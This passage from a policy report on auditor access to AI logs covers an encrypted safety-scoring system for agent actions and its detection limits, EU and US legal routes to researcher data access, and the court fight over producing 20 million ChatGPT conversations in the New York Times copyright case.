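Luo and colleagues tested the scoring on 1,252 recorded actions, 535 of them unsafe. Its F1 score was 0.84, where 1 would mean catching every unsafe action with no false alarms. Encryption changed none of the decisions in 760 comparisons. Scoring took 0.18 seconds per action, or 0.66 seconds including preparation on the user's side.

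SealCall's encryption worked better than its detection. Logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, scored 0.91 on the same inputs and also ran faster under encryption. At the threshold with the best F1 score, SealCall wrongly flagged 11 per cent of safe actions and caught about 83 per cent of unsafe ones. If 100 actions in a million were unsafe, it would stop about 83 of them and about 112,000 harmless ones.

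SealCall, which is meant to judge whether an agent has permission to act, also failed a test of changed permissions. The researchers wrote 80 scenarios, each with a safe case and an unsafe one. The proposed action was the same in both cases, but a detail such as the authorised recipient differed. They worded each case in two ways, and SealCall did not get all four versions right in any scenario.

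SealCall protects users from a security company that might pry, but it would not help an outside auditor hold a developer to account. The service never learns what the agent did or whether the user's software blocked it, so it has nothing to report to the auditor. The design also assumes that the service calculates scores honestly, since a malicious service could return a false one.

### Access by law and contract

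Developers can refuse any of these arrangements. In OpenMined's early projects, the owner of the data or model could reject any question the researchers proposed. Beers and Toner therefore want legislation to back up the technology. They point to a US bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to share internal information with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation has vetted.

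Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator decides who qualifies. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, and they must publish the results free of charge. A company can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must then propose another way to provide the data.

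This right applies to a chatbot only if the Commission designates the service as a very large platform or search engine. It suits user data better than a developer's tests of an unreleased model. The EU's code of practice requires developers to send samples from those tests to the AI Office.

Without such a law, the company chooses its own examiners. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that company-run access programmes seemed to favour researchers with personal connections and sometimes did not reply to others. It also reports that companies had suspended researchers' accounts for testing models without permission. The paper asks developers to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith or suspend their accounts. That promise would help auditors run new tests, but it would not give them access to existing logs.

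Courts can force a company to hand over its logs. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, and a judge can issue a protective order that limits who may see the evidence and what they may do with it.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other news organisations later joined. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of these logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

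OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing of 10 December that it stores the logs in compressed form and would have to decompress all of them to run a search. The two sides therefore agreed on a sample. The news organisations first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million and settled for 20 million, which they picked from a list that did not show the contents. OpenAI began removing identifying details from the sample, but wanted to hand over only the conversations relevant to the plaintiffs' articles.

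In an *Order* dated 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why the existing protective order and its own "exhaustive de-identification" would fail to protect users. She also cited a California court's order that Anthropic give music publishers a full sample of five million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered that sample. On 3 December Wang refused to reconsider. She found that conversations reproducing articles were relevant to the plaintiffs' claims, and that the rest were relevant to OpenAI's defence because they showed what else people do with ChatGPT.

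OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to overturn the order. Its filing made several objections on behalf of users:

- Removing names, contact details and identifying numbers leaves the private content in place, such as a user's account of their finances or immigration status.
- The users had no part in the lawsuit and no chance to object.
- The court had refused to make the Times hand over its own staff's chats with OpenAI's models, although they contained the same kind of private material.
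- By the plaintiffs' own estimate, only 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of conversations were specifically relevant. OpenAI had offered to find those with search terms and text matching, and to describe the rest with automated labels.

The News Plaintiffs (2025) had already called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence, but outside critics shared the concern. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* dismissed both protections Wang relied on as "nonsense", because researchers have often traced supposedly anonymous data back to people. The location traces from Nagoya support that criticism, although a protective order bars the recipients from trying to identify anyone.

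Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that he relied on three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. OpenAI had cited an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) explains that Stein considered the privacy interest in chats weaker because users had voluntarily submitted their messages. He also rejected the search proposal, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That standard is lenient, so the decision does not establish that handing over everything was the best way to balance the interests.

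The plaintiffs' estimate implies that between 200 and 1,200 of the 20 million conversations were specifically relevant. OpenAI's proposal was a reasonable way to find them, because the plaintiffs know the text of their own articles and a program can search for it. A safety auditor often has no such text to search for, so the full sample is much more valuable for finding failures that nobody has listed in advance. It would contain about 20 examples of a failure that occurs in one conversation in a million, with the wording intact.

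The dispute over evidence continued after Stein's ruling. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, reported that the news organisations asked the court on 9 July 2026 to punish OpenAI for what they called obstruction. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* adds that they accused the company of deleting chat logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their content. If that is true, it undermines the reason for using a sample. In November the copyright case was still awaiting a ruling on whether it could be decided without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

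### What restricted access costs

Users have to trust everyone who receives the records. Noise protects them even if a recipient is dishonest, but a protective order can only deter leaks through the threat of punishment, and a leaked conversation can't be recalled. Users have few other protections. Privacy policies generally warn that companies may share data to meet legal obligations, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes a former Federal Trade Commission lawyer as saying that the law in this area is "so, so weak".

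Legal access is also slow. The news organisations first asked for the logs in May 2024, and Stein ruled 20 months later. An AI developer may release several models in that time, so an audit that took as long would cover a model that few people still used. But adding noise does not necessarily save time, since Facebook's noised release also took 20 months.

The public has to take the auditor's word for the findings. Facebook's data on shared links was open to dozens of academics, and one of them eventually noticed that half of the American users were missing. If a single institute examines a developer's logs under a confidentiality agreement, nobody else can catch its mistakes. An institute that depends on the developer's goodwill for its next audit may also hesitate to publish bad news.

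Enclaves could reduce this problem a little. If the auditor published the attestation report alongside the results, anyone could confirm which program produced them, provided the source code was public and outsiders could reproduce the builds. The report would not show whether the developer had loaded all of its logs. To check that, a second auditor would need independent evidence of what the logs should contain, such as records of conversations the auditor's own staff had held with the model beforehand.
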